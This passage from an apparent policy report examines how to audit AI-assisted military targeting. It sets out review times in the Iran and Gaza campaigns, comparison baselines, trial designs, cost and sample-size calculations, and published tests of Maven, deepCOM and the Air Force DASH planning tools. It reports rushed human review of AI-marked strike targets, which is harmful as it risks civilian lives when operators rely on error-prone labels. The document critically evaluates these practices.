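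Interviews can reveal what logs omit, such as an instruction to clear the queue before the end of a shift. But officers may not remember one target among hundreds, and few will readily admit that they approved a strike without checking the target. Their general views are also a weak guide to what they do. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed officers at two US war colleges and found that they trusted AI more when it had some human control and international oversight. This is useful evidence about attitudes, but a tired officer who approves of human control may still accept a label without checking it.

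The auditor should interview people separately, soon after the decision, and ask first what they did and then why. If an officer says they always watch the video but the log shows they opened it for 11 of 60 targets, the auditor should show them the log and ask about the difference. It may have an innocent explanation, such as a colleague watching the same video on another screen.

### The pace of the strikes on Iran

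The American campaign against Iran in 2026 made review time a public issue. New Kerala's *US Reveals Epic Fury* reports that General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, described strikes on more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) says Central Command used Maven to generate and prioritise roughly that many, at more than twice the pace of the opening of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. It adds that Maven's managers have since spoken of 5,000 targets in a day, and that intelligence officials have set a goal of 1,000 good targeting decisions an hour.

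The time available to review each target depends on how many reviewers there are. A thousand targets a day is one every 86 seconds, but if 50 reviewers were on duty throughout the day and each target needed only one of them, each review could take 72 minutes. With 10 reviewers, it could take about 14 minutes. At 1,000 decisions an hour, 50 reviewers would have three minutes for each decision. Staff may also have prepared many of the first day's targets months earlier. An auditor would need the number of reviewers on each shift, the date of each target file and the time each person spent on it, none of which is public.

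Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, said on 11 March that humans would always make the final decisions and that AI could do in seconds work that had taken hours or days (quoted in Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco 2026, *Beyond Targeting*). DefenseScoop notes that he did not identify the systems involved. Both claims may be true, but they don't show how much checking came before the final decision. In September, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control (Oliverio 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

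Kane and Chaudhry go further, claiming that nobody inside or outside the programme can say how many of Maven's identifications during the campaign were correct. They cannot know everything in the classified records, but the Department could answer them by publishing how many of those identifications it has since checked and what share were wrong.

### Lavender and the 20-second review

The most widely quoted figure for review time comes from Israel's war in Gaza. In April 2024 the magazine +972 reported that Lavender, a system that scores how likely each person is to belong to a militant group, had marked about 37,000 people. One source said they usually spent about "20 seconds" on each target before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was male. The report, excerpted in Longreads' *Lavender the AI Machine Directing Israel's Bombing Spree in Gaza* (2024), also said that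 the army knew the system was wrong in roughly 10 per cent of cases.

The Israeli military disputes this account. In a reply quoted in The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza*, it said its analysts "must conduct independent examinations" to verify that targets meet the legal definitions. It also rejected "outright" the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes, according to Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024). Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting by The Washington Post, think the early accounts of reviews lasting only seconds were probably wrong. They think the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept.

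The two sides are partly describing different things. Some analysts could spend 20 seconds on a target even under a rule that they must examine each one, and one person's recollection does not show what was usual. Logs of review times and of the sources that analysts opened could settle much of the dispute, but no outside auditor has published them.

Even if both figures are accurate, an auditor could not calculate an over-reliance rate without also knowing how many of the software's errors, put at 10 per cent, the reviewers rejected. What the reviewers reportedly checked is more informative than how long they took. Confirming that a target is male can reveal that a woman was wrongly marked as a militant, but it cannot reveal the same error for a male civilian, however long the reviewer takes.

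### When faster review is better review

Defenders of these systems reply that a faster review may also be a better one. Dobos and colleagues describe an optimistic view in which forces that can keep up with the pace of war are more likely to stay within the law. Software could also give analysts more time to think. Project Maven's first director recalled that staff spent 97 per cent of their time gathering data, which would leave less than two minutes in an hour for analysis. If software cut the gathering to 10 minutes and the analyst then thought for five, the work would take a quarter of the time and include more than twice as much thought.

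That is plausible, and an auditor can test it. The logs should separate the time staff spend collecting evidence from the time they spend judging it. The defenders have a good case if only collection has become shorter, but not if the command has used the saved time to queue more targets and analysts now judge each one more quickly.

Evaluators can measure the effect of time pressure more fairly by assigning time limits at random in an exercise than by comparing fast and slow decisions in operational records. The records would mislead because officers decide easy cases quickly and usually get them right. Suppose that in the exercise officers accept 70 per cent of planted errors when they have 20 seconds, 40 per cent with two minutes and 38 per cent with five. The ministry would then have good reason to require two minutes but little reason to require five. It could also use these results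 when planners propose more targets than the staff on duty can review.

Speed can matter even if every decision is correct. The law of armed conflict permits attacks on military objectives but does not require an army to strike every one, and armies have often held back because they lacked the capacity. Shereshevsky argues that software removes this limit. In Shereshevsky's illustration, a traditional process might identify 100 lawful targets in a year, while an AI system might identify 50 in a day. Armies could then cause far more destruction even if every strike were lawful. Shereshevsky acknowledges that the argument is theoretical, and armies might pursue as many targets as they could without AI.

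Examining decisions one at a time would not reveal this effect, so the auditor should also record how many targets the command nominated each week, and how many lawful targets it chose not to attack, before and after it adopted the software. Commanders and ministers, rather than the auditor, should judge whether the command ought to have attacked fewer lawful targets.

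## Designing a fair comparison with the legacy system

An AI tool can improve officers' decisions and still be a poor purchase if more analysts or a better map could have improved them as much. A command cannot fight the same month both with and without the tool, so every comparison needs a substitute for one of the two, such as an earlier period, another unit or a simulated war.

### Choosing the baseline

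An AI programme usually brings new money, staff and data links along with the software. If auditors compare the new system with the legacy system as it was before the programme, they credit the AI with the effects of all these changes. Two other baselines help to separate those effects.

| Baseline | What the comparison can show | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The legacy system as it was | Whether the work improved after the change | Some of the improvement may have nothing to do with AI |
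| The legacy system with the same extra money or staff | Whether AI was the best use of the money | Nobody has run this version, so evaluators must build or estimate it |
| A simpler tool without AI, such as a shared map | Whether the improvement required AI | A programme office can choose a weak tool to make the AI look good |

Analysts once carried printouts between terminals, so some of the time Maven saves may come from putting the data on one map rather than from its AI models. Evaluators could test this by running part of an exercise with the models switched off. The National Research Council's *Improved Operational Testing and Evaluation* suggested a similar trial for the US Army's Stryker armoured vehicle, with its digital picture of the battlefield degraded or turned off. The Army planned to compare a whole Stryker brigade with a light infantry brigade. The Council noted that the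 Army could also have tested a different system with the new brigade's infrastructure, to separate the vehicle's value from the brigade's.

Evaluators need to define what "without AI" means for the comparison group. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 16 experts who had run studies of how access to language models changes people's performance. Some of those studies gave the comparison group only a basic internet search, while others gave it human experts or different software. A targeting cell "without AI" might still have an AI assistant in its office software, so evaluators should list every tool that each group may use.

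A fair comparison should also let the old system perform at its best. In 2018 and 2019 the Department of Defense tested how well the F-35A fighter and the much older A-10C attack aircraft supported ground troops. The War Zone's *A-10 Vs F-35 Close Air Support Flyoff Report Finally Emerges* (2023) reports that the F-35A had limited means of exchanging data with troops, so the testers relied almost entirely on voice radio. The A-10C's pilots could not use their own digital links, and the official report acknowledged that this probably slowed them down. The testers also left out high-threat missions, for which the A-10C was not designed and in which the F-35A was likely to have the greatest advantage. A comparison of targeting systems should include both the routine work that the old process did well and the surges for which the ministry bought the new one.

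### Before-and-after figures and replayed cases

Evaluators have five main designs to choose from. They differ in cost and in what they can establish.

| Design | What evaluators do | Typical cost |
|---|---|---|
| Before-and-after | Compare records from before and after the change | Low, if somebody kept the records |
| Replay | Run past cases through the new system | Low to moderate |
| Parallel running | Run the software on live data and hide its outputs from officers | Moderate |
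| Randomised exercise | Assign officers or cases by lot to work with or without the software | High |
| Staggered introduction | Give the software to some units earlier than others and compare them | Low, if the ministry plans it before the roll-out |

A before-and-after comparison is often the only one a ministry has, but much else changes at the same time. If the average decision takes 60 minutes in winter and 20 in summer, the software may have helped, but so may clearer skies, more staff or an enemy that has moved into the open. The first plan for the Stryker test had this flaw because the Army intended to run the two brigades' trials at different times of year. After the Council objected, the Army scheduled them close together. It also used separate teams so that neither brigade benefited from what the players had learned in the other's trials.

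Auditors can't make a fair comparison unless someone measured the old process. The British government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* (2025) advises evaluators to document "business as usual" in detail before the AI is introduced. For a targeting cell, that means recording the time each decision took, the errors, the number of staff and the difficulty of the cases.

Replay is safe because the events are over, and evaluators can repeat it for every new version of the software. They can give the model old drone video and compare its labels with the truth, or ask officers who do not know the cases to decide them again with the software's help. But developers may have trained the model on the same video. To prevent this, the US rules for operational tests of AI (DoD, 2024) require testers to keep a separate set of data that developers never see. As issued, the rules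 did not cover generative AI, which includes Maven's language models.

The archive can also favour the old process. If it contains only the 100 launchers that analysts found at the time, the analysts score 100 per cent and the software can at best match them, even if it would have found 30 more. Archived cases are also tidier than live ones. *TRIAGE*, a review of medical AI, warns that tests on past cases can substantially overestimate reliability in a clinic, where staff face interruptions and incomplete information. A targeting cell under attack has the same problems, so replaying archived cases is better for rejecting a bad tool than for approving a good one.

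### Running the software with its outputs hidden

In parallel running, the software processes live data while officers work as before and never see its output. Hospitals call this a silent trial or shadow mode. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes such a trial in Britain's National Health Service. The AI examined current X-rays, but no radiologist or other clinician saw its findings, so it could not delay anyone's care or bias a diagnosis. The researchers compared the results afterwards.

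A military command could run a silent trial of a new detector for several weeks before letting officers use it. The evaluators would see how the detector handles current weather and enemy behaviour, and real gaps in the data. They would have to write much of the procedure themselves, because even medicine has no formal guidelines for silent trials, according to *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence*.

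Running the software in parallel with its outputs hidden from officers shows how good it is, but not what officers would do with it. *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare*, a review of 54 randomised trials, describes a system that found substantially more potentially missing diagnoses than standard practice did. Clinicians accepted few of its alerts, and the quality of care did not significantly improve. Parallel running also cannot show how the software would change what the command looks at. A live detector might have led the command to send a drone to a different valley, but the comparison cannot include images that were never taken.

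Secrecy also creates a moral problem. If the hidden output shows a family entering a house that officers are about to strike, the evaluators cannot withhold that information to protect the trial. The plan should make one person, outside both the command and the programme office, responsible for watching for such cases and warning the commander. The evaluators should then record the case separately, because the warning has changed its outcome.

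### Randomised exercises

Random assignment is the best protection against choosing convenient cases. If evaluators randomly assign officers to work with or without the software, the two groups should be equally able on average, and a large enough difference in their results is probably due to the software.

The groups also need equal preparation. In 2002 the US Army compared the Stryker with the older M-113A3 troop carrier by giving similar platoons the same missions against the same opposing force. GAO's *Military Transformation* (2003) reports that the platoons took part in a 20-day training exercise beforehand, and that their brigade commander certified them as similarly staffed and trained. An exercise to test targeting software should likewise use officers who are fluent in the old process.

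Such officers are becoming harder to find. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI, had to treat the results of a large experiment with software developers as unreliable, mainly because more and more developers declined to take part if they might have to work without AI. The developers who would have gained most from AI were probably the most likely to refuse, so the measured gain was probably smaller than the real one. A commander who orders officers to work without the software cannot make them try as hard as they would with it.

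Officers in the group without the software may also look at a colleague's screen. The experts whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed suggest restricted laptops, separate rooms and an amnesty after the study, in which participants can admit to breaking the rules without penalty. An amnesty would be especially useful in an armed force, where people may fear punishment for disobeying an instruction. Officers will always know whether they have the software, and their expectations of it may affect their work. The experts who mark the decisions need not know which officers had it, as long as somebody first removes the software's labels from the files.

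Evaluators can also randomise cases instead of people. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) show in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* that this can partly make up for the missing ground truth on cases that nobody followed up. In an invented example, officers decide whether to send a second drone to look at each of 1,000 vehicles that analysts have flagged as suspicious. The officers see the software's label for a random half of the vehicles.

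| | With the label | Without the label |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | 500 | 500 |
| Second drone sent, launcher found | 360 | 330 |
| Second drone sent, no launcher | 40 | 50 |
| No drone sent, truth unknown | 100 | 120 |

The label prevented 10 wasted flights. Because the vehicles were divided at random, each half should contain about the same number of launchers. Officers who saw the label found 30 more launchers, so they must have missed about 30 fewer. The label therefore prevented roughly 40 errors in 500 decisions, which lowered the error rate by about 8 percentage points. The method gives this difference but not the error rate in either half, because nobody knows how many launchers the officers missed. Because the method withholds help from some live decisions, a command should use it for tasks such as this one and not for strikes.

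Ben-Michael and colleagues applied the method to a court in Wisconsin, where a judge decided whether to require cash bail and saw a computer's recommendation in randomly selected cases. The judge agreed with the recommendation about 5.6 percentage points more often when shown it, but made no fewer errors. An auditor who measured only how much the software changed the judge's decisions would have concluded that it was working.

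Staggered introduction avoids the artificial conditions of an exercise because the units do real work.

### Staggered introduction across units

Large organisations rarely give everyone new software on the same day. If the order is random, the units still waiting can serve as a comparison group. *AI-Assisted Chest X-Ray Interpretation in Resource-Limited Settings* sets out such a trial in Brazil, where cities switch from ordinary to AI-assisted X-ray reading at different times. Every city eventually gets the software, which makes the trial easier for doctors to accept. *A Novel Playbook for Pragmatic Trial Operations* explains that the University of Wisconsin's hospitals used the same design for software that drafts medical notes because they could not practically introduce it to every clinician at once.

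Imagine that half of an army's targeting cells receive an AI tool in January and the rest will receive it in July. By June, the average time per decision has changed as follows:

| | Before January | June | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cells with the tool | 60 minutes | 20 minutes | 40 minutes saved |
| Cells still waiting | 60 minutes | 45 minutes | 15 minutes saved |
| Estimated effect of the tool | | | 25 minutes saved |

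Cells using the tool saved 40 minutes, but cells still waiting for it saved 15, perhaps through practice or a faster data link. The better estimate of the tool's effect is therefore the difference, 25 minutes. Statisticians call this method difference-in-differences. A before-and-after comparison would attribute all 40 minutes to the tool.

This comparison is valid only if, without the tool, the cells that received it would have improved by the same 15 minutes as the others. If the army gave the tool to its keenest cells, which would have reached 35 minutes anyway, the true effect is only 15 minutes. Choosing the early cells at random makes this imbalance less likely, though with only four or six cells it could still happen by chance. The auditor can also check whether the two groups were improving at the same rate in the months before January.

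The groups can also influence each other. If the early cells share their finished target files, the waiting cells will speed up partly because of the tool. If 5 of the 15 minutes they save come from this sharing, the tool really saves 30 minutes, not 25. The evaluators should make the same calculation for errors, since a cell can save 25 minutes by skipping checks.

This design is no longer available for Maven as a whole, because every US combatant command already uses the system. The Department of Defense can still stagger the release of new functions. The British *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* suggests randomising encouragement or training where everyone already has access. The Marine Corps, for example, could randomly choose which units receive intensive Maven training first, then compare their decisions with those of units that have only the accounts. This would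 measure only the effect of the additional training and use, so it would not fully answer the auditor's question, but it would reveal more than a survey of satisfied users.

The legislature can keep this comparison possible for future systems. Congress barred the Air Force from retiring the A-10 until the Department of Defense had examined how well the F-35 performed the A-10's missions, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Finishes F-35, A-10 Comparison Testing*. A similar condition on targeting software would require the ministry to keep the old tools, and some people who can use them, until the test ends.

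### More targets and more mistakes

Faster software lets a command produce more nominations, and percentages then become a poor guide. In the following invented example, the new process is slightly less accurate and three times as productive:

| Per day | Old process | New process | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominations | 100 | 300 | +200 |
| Share correct | 84% | 80% | −4 points |
| Correct nominations | 84 | 240 | +156 |
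| Wrong nominations | 16 | 60 | +44 |

Correct nominations have almost tripled and wrong ones have almost quadrupled, so a supporter and a critic can each cite an accurate figure. To compare the two changes, let *V* be the value of a correct nomination and *H* the harm from a wrong one. Ignoring running costs, the new process is worthwhile only if 156*V* is greater than 44*H*, which means that the harm from a wrong nomination must be less than about 3.5 times the value of a correct one.

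That threshold is probably too generous to the AI. The old process may already have found the most important targets, and if the extra correct nominations are worth only half as much as the earlier ones, the threshold falls to about 1.8. The threshold also depends on the baseline. If the money spent on the AI could instead have doubled the old staff at the same accuracy, they would have produced 168 correct nominations and 32 wrong ones. The AI would then add 72 correct and 28 wrong, for a threshold of about 2.6. If the money could have tripled the staff, they would have produced 252 correct nominations and 48 wrong ones, which is more correct and fewer wrong than the AI produced.

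A fair comparison must include the time officers have to check each nomination. Suppose the legacy process produces 100 nominations a day, 16 of them wrong, and the AI-based process produces 300, 60 of them wrong. With 50 staff-hours a day for checking, officers can spend 30 minutes on each nomination from the legacy process but only 10 on each from the AI-based one. If an exercise showed that officers reject three-quarters of wrong nominations when they have 30 minutes and half when they have 10, they would approve 4 wrong nominations a day under the legacy process and 30 under the AI-based one. An auditor should therefore follow both processes through to the approved target.

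Volume is a dangerous measure of success. Gallitelli (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, recalls that American commanders in Vietnam measured progress by counting enemy dead, and that units exaggerated the figures to please their superiors. In a later survey of US commanders, only 2 per cent thought the count was an effective measure. A command judged by its number of nominations has a similar incentive to lower its standards.

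### What the law takes out of the calculation

The law of armed conflict does not allow a commander to offset an unlawful attack against successful ones. Its rule of proportionality compares the civilian harm expected from each attack with the military advantage of that attack alone. The 156 extra correct nominations therefore do not affect whether the strike on the lorry was lawful. The duty to take feasible precautions also applies to each attack, so a command cannot skip a feasible check on one target because it checked 200 others well.

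A tool that is wrong 20 per cent of the time is not unlawful for that reason alone. Under the law, commanders are judged on the information reasonably available to them at the time, and a wrong nomination that an officer rejects harms nobody. But once a ministry knows the error rate, it also knows how much checking the tool's nominations need, and would find it harder to justify giving officers 10 minutes for that checking if 30 were practicable.

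Ministries should set the legal limits before they add up costs and benefits. If a process leaves officers unable to verify targets as the law requires, it fails, however many launchers it finds. Comparing costs and benefits is useful only for choosing between processes that meet those limits. Even then, the report should list civilian harm separately. The National Research Council advised the Army to measure civilian casualties in the Stryker test and not to combine its measures of effectiveness into a single score.

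### How many cases a comparison needs

Telling a process that is 84 per cent correct from one that is 80 per cent correct takes many more cases than most exercises contain. Evaluators usually want no more than a 5 per cent chance of reporting a difference that does not exist, and at least an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real one. The second figure is the test's power. For two separate groups, or arms, the number of cases in each is approximately:

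*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The constants 1.96 and 0.84 come from the 5 per cent and 80 per cent requirements, and *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two accuracy rates. (That 0.84 is also the old process's accuracy is a coincidence.) With rates of 0.84 and 0.80, the formula gives about 1,440 cases in each arm. Smaller differences need far more:

| Accuracy of the two processes | Cases per arm |
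|---|---|
| 84% and 76% | 390 |
| 84% and 80% | 1,440 |
| 84% and 82% | 5,530 |

An exercise with 150 cases in each arm would detect the fall from 84 to 80 per cent only about 15 per cent of the time, so a ministry that found "no significant difference" would have learned almost nothing about whether such a fall had occurred.

The required sample is often larger because decisions by the same officer tend to resemble each other. If each officer decides 20 cases and the correlation between one officer's decisions is 0.05, the evaluators must multiply the sample by 1 + 19 × 0.05, or 1.95. They would need about 2,800 cases in each arm, decided by about 140 officers.

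Giving the same cases to both groups reduces the number of cases needed. Only the cases on which the two processes differ then help to show which is better. If the old process alone is right in 8 per cent of cases and the new one alone in 4 per cent, about 590 cases are enough to detect the difference. This figure does not allow for similarity between decisions made by the same officer. Each case must go to different officers in the two groups, so that nobody remembers the answer.

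Showing that a new system is almost as good as the old one can be even harder. If the true accuracy of both is 84 per cent, evaluators need about 16,600 cases for each system to have an 80 per cent chance of showing, with 95 per cent confidence, that the new one is no more than one percentage point worse. That is more than the number of targets US forces struck in the war with Iran. A ministry that sets such a margin in its criteria should either fund the test or say that it will accept more uncertainty.

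Large military tests can also have too few trials. The National Research Council found that the Stryker test would not have enough to meet the usual statistical standards, and suspected the same of most major US programmes. It recommended combining the results with data from earlier tests, training and similar systems. Combining data can also help when testing targeting software, but data from an older model or an easier exercise may make the new system look better than it is. The auditor should ask for the result with and without the added data.

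### Counting the full cost

The licence is the easiest cost to find but may not be the largest. A full account also includes computing, connections to other systems, labelled data, testing of each new version, and the time officers spend in training instead of at work. The old system had its own licences, repairs and staff, and the ministry should count as savings only the costs it has stopped paying. If Maven replaced eight systems but three still run as backups, the ministry is still paying for those three.

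The cost of verification staff is easy to overlook because it may not appear in the budget. If the AI-based system produces three times as many nominations as the legacy system, checking each one for the same 30 minutes takes 150 staff-hours a day instead of 50. A ministry that does not hire the additional staff has not made a real saving on wages, because its checks become less careful. A fair comparison either funds the same checking per nomination in both processes or measures the errors that result from the shortfall.

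The earlier calculation can include these costs. If the new process's extra daily running cost equals the value of 24 correct nominations, its net gain falls from 156 to 132. Dividing 132 by the 44 extra wrong nominations gives a threshold of 3, down from about 3.5.

The cost of lost skills is harder to estimate. An A-10 pilot quoted by The War Zone said that pilots cared less about keeping the aircraft than about preserving what they knew about supporting troops, and that theirs was the only Air Force community still training airborne controllers to direct other aircraft's strikes. Analysts who find vehicles in raw video may have similar knowledge, which the command will need if an enemy jams the network or learns to deceive the detector. To estimate the cost of losing it, the ministry could budget for a group of analysts who regularly work without the software and test them every year on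 comparable cases. If their accuracy falls, the ministry can add the cost of retraining to the account.

Once the old tools and skills are gone, the AI system's supplier can raise its price at renewal with less fear of losing the customer. The ministry should therefore compare costs over the system's expected life, including the cost of leaving the supplier, and not just over the first contract.

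### Fixing the measures before the results are known

A programme office that chooses its measures after seeing the data can nearly always find one that improved. The people who built or bought the system should therefore not make the final decision on how to judge it. The operational test authority is the natural choice to write the test plan, with comments from the commands, lawyers and programme office. The independent auditor should review the plan before testing starts and later check whether the testers followed it. If the auditor wrote the plan, nobody independent would be left to review it.

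Congress required the Defense Department's director of operational testing to approve the Army's plan for comparing the Stryker with an older vehicle before the Army could carry it out. The director approved the part on effectiveness in August 2002, shortly before the trials began. But according to GAO, the director approved the cost part only on 17 December, as the Army submitted its finished report. GAO found the costs reasonable, but approval that late could not have prevented the Army from choosing favourable assumptions.

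The plan should state the baseline, the main measure of benefit, the main measure of harm, the smallest difference that matters, the number of cases and the reasons for excluding any of them. It should also name the groups of cases that the evaluators will examine separately, such as targets in towns. Writing a mock report with invented data before the test, as the National Research Council suggested, is a good way to find gaps in the plan. If the commander, the lawyer and the budget official cannot agree on what an imaginary 4-point fall in accuracy would mean for the decision to buy, they are unlikely to agree once the figure is real and people stand to gain or lose from it.

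Approving the test plan is not enough if the testers can depart from it unnoticed. The F-35A and A-10C were supposed to fly matched pairs of missions under conditions as similar as possible. The testers did not fly all the planned missions or ensure that every one had a match. According to the official report, the data were still sufficient for its conclusions. That may be true, but it is hard to check from the published text. An auditor should receive a dated list of every departure and the reason for it, written before anyone analyses the results.

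The ministry should also commit to a publication date. In the A-10 comparison, the flights ended in March 2019, the official report is dated February 2022, and the public saw a heavily redacted copy only in 2023, after the watchdog group POGO requested it and sued. By then the Air Force was already planning to retire the last A-10s by the end of the decade. A targeting system may go through several models in four years, so a comparison published that late could describe software that is no longer in use.

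## What published comparisons with older methods have found

Armed forces have published few comparisons of AI with older methods, and most of those measure speed or staffing. There is less evidence about correctness, and none of the comparisons below tracks the results of decisions in a war.

### A randomised experiment with German soldiers

In *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence*, Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues (2025) tested an analysis tool called deepCOM with 30 soldiers. All were studying for a master's degree in intelligence at the University of the Bundeswehr Munich, which belongs to the German armed forces. The researchers randomly chose which soldiers could use the tool's AI functions.

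The soldiers had to brief a commander on the sarin attack on the Syrian town of Khan Shaykhun in April 2017, using 50 news articles in several languages. About a third of the articles were useful, a third mentioned the attack in passing, and the rest were distractions that also contained the words "Syria" and "poison gas". The soldiers had 25 minutes to answer questions, citing a source for each answer, and five more minutes to rate how likely statements were to be true.

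Everyone used the same browser interface. The AI group could ask questions in ordinary German, read automatic summaries and see names, places and dates highlighted. The control group could search by keyword and see the first words of each paragraph. This is a good baseline because it separates the effect of the AI functions from that of having all the articles in one place.

Seven experienced military analysts did the same task without AI or a time limit, and the researchers scored the soldiers' answers against theirs. The AI group averaged 18.2 points and the control group 11.5. The AI group did better on 20 of the 21 questions, and its probability ratings were closer to the analysts'. It was no more confident in its ratings than the control group.

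One soldier dropped out for technical reasons, which left 14 people with AI and 15 without. A study with such small groups can show that a large benefit is probably real, but it cannot measure its size precisely. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the AI group's lead, calculated from the published averages and spreads, runs from about 2 to 12 points.

Small groups are even less informative about individual tasks. Nitzl and colleagues conclude that AI helped mainly with questions that had short, factual answers, because they found no significant gain on the three sets of questions that needed longer arguments. The scores give only weak support for this:

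| Questions | Score with AI | Score without AI | Relative gain | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1, factual | 3.6 | 2.5 | 45% | Yes |
| Task 3, factual | 3.6 | 2.1 | 67% | Yes |
| Task 2, argumentative | 2.5 | 2.2 | 14% | No |
| Task 5, argumentative | 1.7 | 1.0 | 71% | No |
| Task 6 (second part), argumentative | 1.5 | 0.9 | 73% | No |

On two of the three argumentative sets, the relative gain was as large as on the factual ones, but individual scores varied too much for a sample of 29 people to confirm it. Both groups ran short of time towards the end, which makes the results on the later questions harder to interpret.

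The AI search tool gave wrong answers to both trap questions, a weakness that matters for targeting. One question asked which other nations had taken part in the American air strike that followed, when none had. Both times, the tool found a passage that seemed to fit and gave a wrong answer. An analyst who asked what evidence showed that a lorry carried a missile launcher might also get a plausible but wrong answer. The paper does not report how many soldiers accepted the wrong answers, so it gives no over-reliance rate.

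The experiment does not show how much time AI saves, either, because a timer stopped both the AI group and the control group at 30 minutes. Nitzl and colleagues suggest a saving by comparing the AI group's time with the experts' average of 3 hours 49 minutes.

Another drawback of marking against experts, which the paper acknowledges, is that a soldier would get no credit for noticing something the experts had missed. One of the four authors worked for Aleph Alpha, a German AI company, though the paper declares no commercial conflict of interest. The result is good evidence that these AI functions can help junior analysts search a small set of documents under time pressure. Experienced analysts might gain less, because they already know where to look, or more, because they can spot the tool's mistakes.

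### Maven's 60 per cent and the analysts' 84

According to Kane and Chaudhry, the most recent public test results comparing the Maven Smart System with people date from 2024. The 18th Airborne Corps, the US Army formation that developed the system for targeting, found that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time and human analysts 84 per cent. The figures became public through a press report. Kane and Chaudhry do not give the number of images, the types of object or the weather.

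These figures are now dated. CSIS writes that Maven's performance has "by all accounts" improved dramatically since then, but cites no measurement. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of the journalist Katrina Manson's book on Project Maven, reports an even lower earlier figure, with more than half of the detections wrong when special forces first used the software in Somalia. The two results are a poor basis for inferring a trend, because the imagery was different and the measure may have been too.

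It is unclear what "60 per cent correct" means. If Maven found 60 of every 100 objects, it could still be more useful than analysts who found 84 of every 100 in the images they examined but had no time to examine them all. If objects are spread evenly, Maven would find more in total whenever the analysts could examine less than about 71 per cent of the images. Such a shortage is realistic, as an executive of the satellite company Maxar told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its imagery. If the figure instead means that 60 of every 100 labels were right, analysts would have to find and reject 40 wrong labels for every 60 correct ones.

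Under either reading, the test compared software with people. A commander deciding whether to use Maven needs to know how analysts with Maven compare with analysts without it, and no publicly available figure shows that.

### Twenty people and two thousand

The best-known claim about staffing comes from *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a CSET study of how the corps developed Maven. It states that about 20 people using the system matched the performance of the US targeting cell in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had more than 2,000 staff. The corps did this in Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises that progressed from simulations to live fire at practice targets.

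Probasco and colleagues interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, and watched one exercise. They kept interviewees anonymous and aimed to explain how the system came about, not to evaluate it. The study does not define "performance" or give a measurement for either cell. CSIS later quoted the passage as the most striking public measure of Maven's productivity, but added no data.

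The two staff counts may not cover the same roles. The 20 people worked in the targeting cell itself, while the 2,000 seem to include staff who supported a cell. At least 21 software and AI companies helped develop the system, and their engineers are not among the 20. The Iraq cell was also finding a real enemy, using the satellites and networks of 2003. An auditor could compare the cells more fairly by counting everyone, including contractors, whose work each cell needed for the same number of similarly difficult targets.

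Claims about speed have similar problems. CSIS describes the strikes on more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war as a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven, which implies an earlier limit of about 100 a day. Kane and Chaudhry put the tempo at more than double that of the opening of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, without saying how much more. If it was close to double, US forces struck several hundred targets a day without Maven, and the two comparisons must count different things, such as all strikes in one and newly found targets in the other.

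An anonymous official told Manson that language models had made targeting another five times faster. GZERO Media (2026) reports what is probably the same claim, that the system could process about 1,000 targets a day before it had language models and 5,000 afterwards. These figures describe capacity, not accuracy. GZERO also reports Manson's warning that the ability to cross-check targets is eroding.

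### The Air Force's planning experiments

The US Air Force has published more about correctness, based on a series of two-week experiments in Las Vegas called DASH. In each, software teams built tools to help battle managers, the officers who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight. DASH 2 and 3 tested whether software could generate courses of action, or alternative plans for a military problem.

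| Experiment | People without AI | AI tools | Published result on correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, 2025 | A first scenario with existing tools | Seven times faster in a similar scenario | No more mistakes than people made |
| DASH 2, 2025 | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | 10 plans in about 8 seconds | "On par" with people, but some plans would not work |
| DASH 3, 2025 | About 19 minutes, 48% of plans viable | Under a minute | 97% of plans viable for the best tool |

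In DASH 1, according to ExecutiveGov, the battle managers used their usual tools first and the prototypes second. Practice may therefore partly explain why they were faster the second time.

Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculates from the DASH 2 figures that the software was about 400 times faster per plan. Major General Robert Claude told reporters that not all of its plans were viable and that the errors were subtle, such as choosing a sensor unsuited to the weather. An expert has to find such errors, and the eight seconds do not include that work. If an officer needed one minute to check each plan, ten plans would take about ten minutes, and the software would be roughly five times faster than people.

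The official account, the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), also reports that two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. An officer who spent ten seconds on each would need 50 minutes to review the solutions to one problem, three times as long as the human teams took to write three plans. The same account mentions an algorithm whose recommendations were 70 per cent valid. Its statement that one adjustment would have raised this above 90 per cent is a prediction rather than a result.

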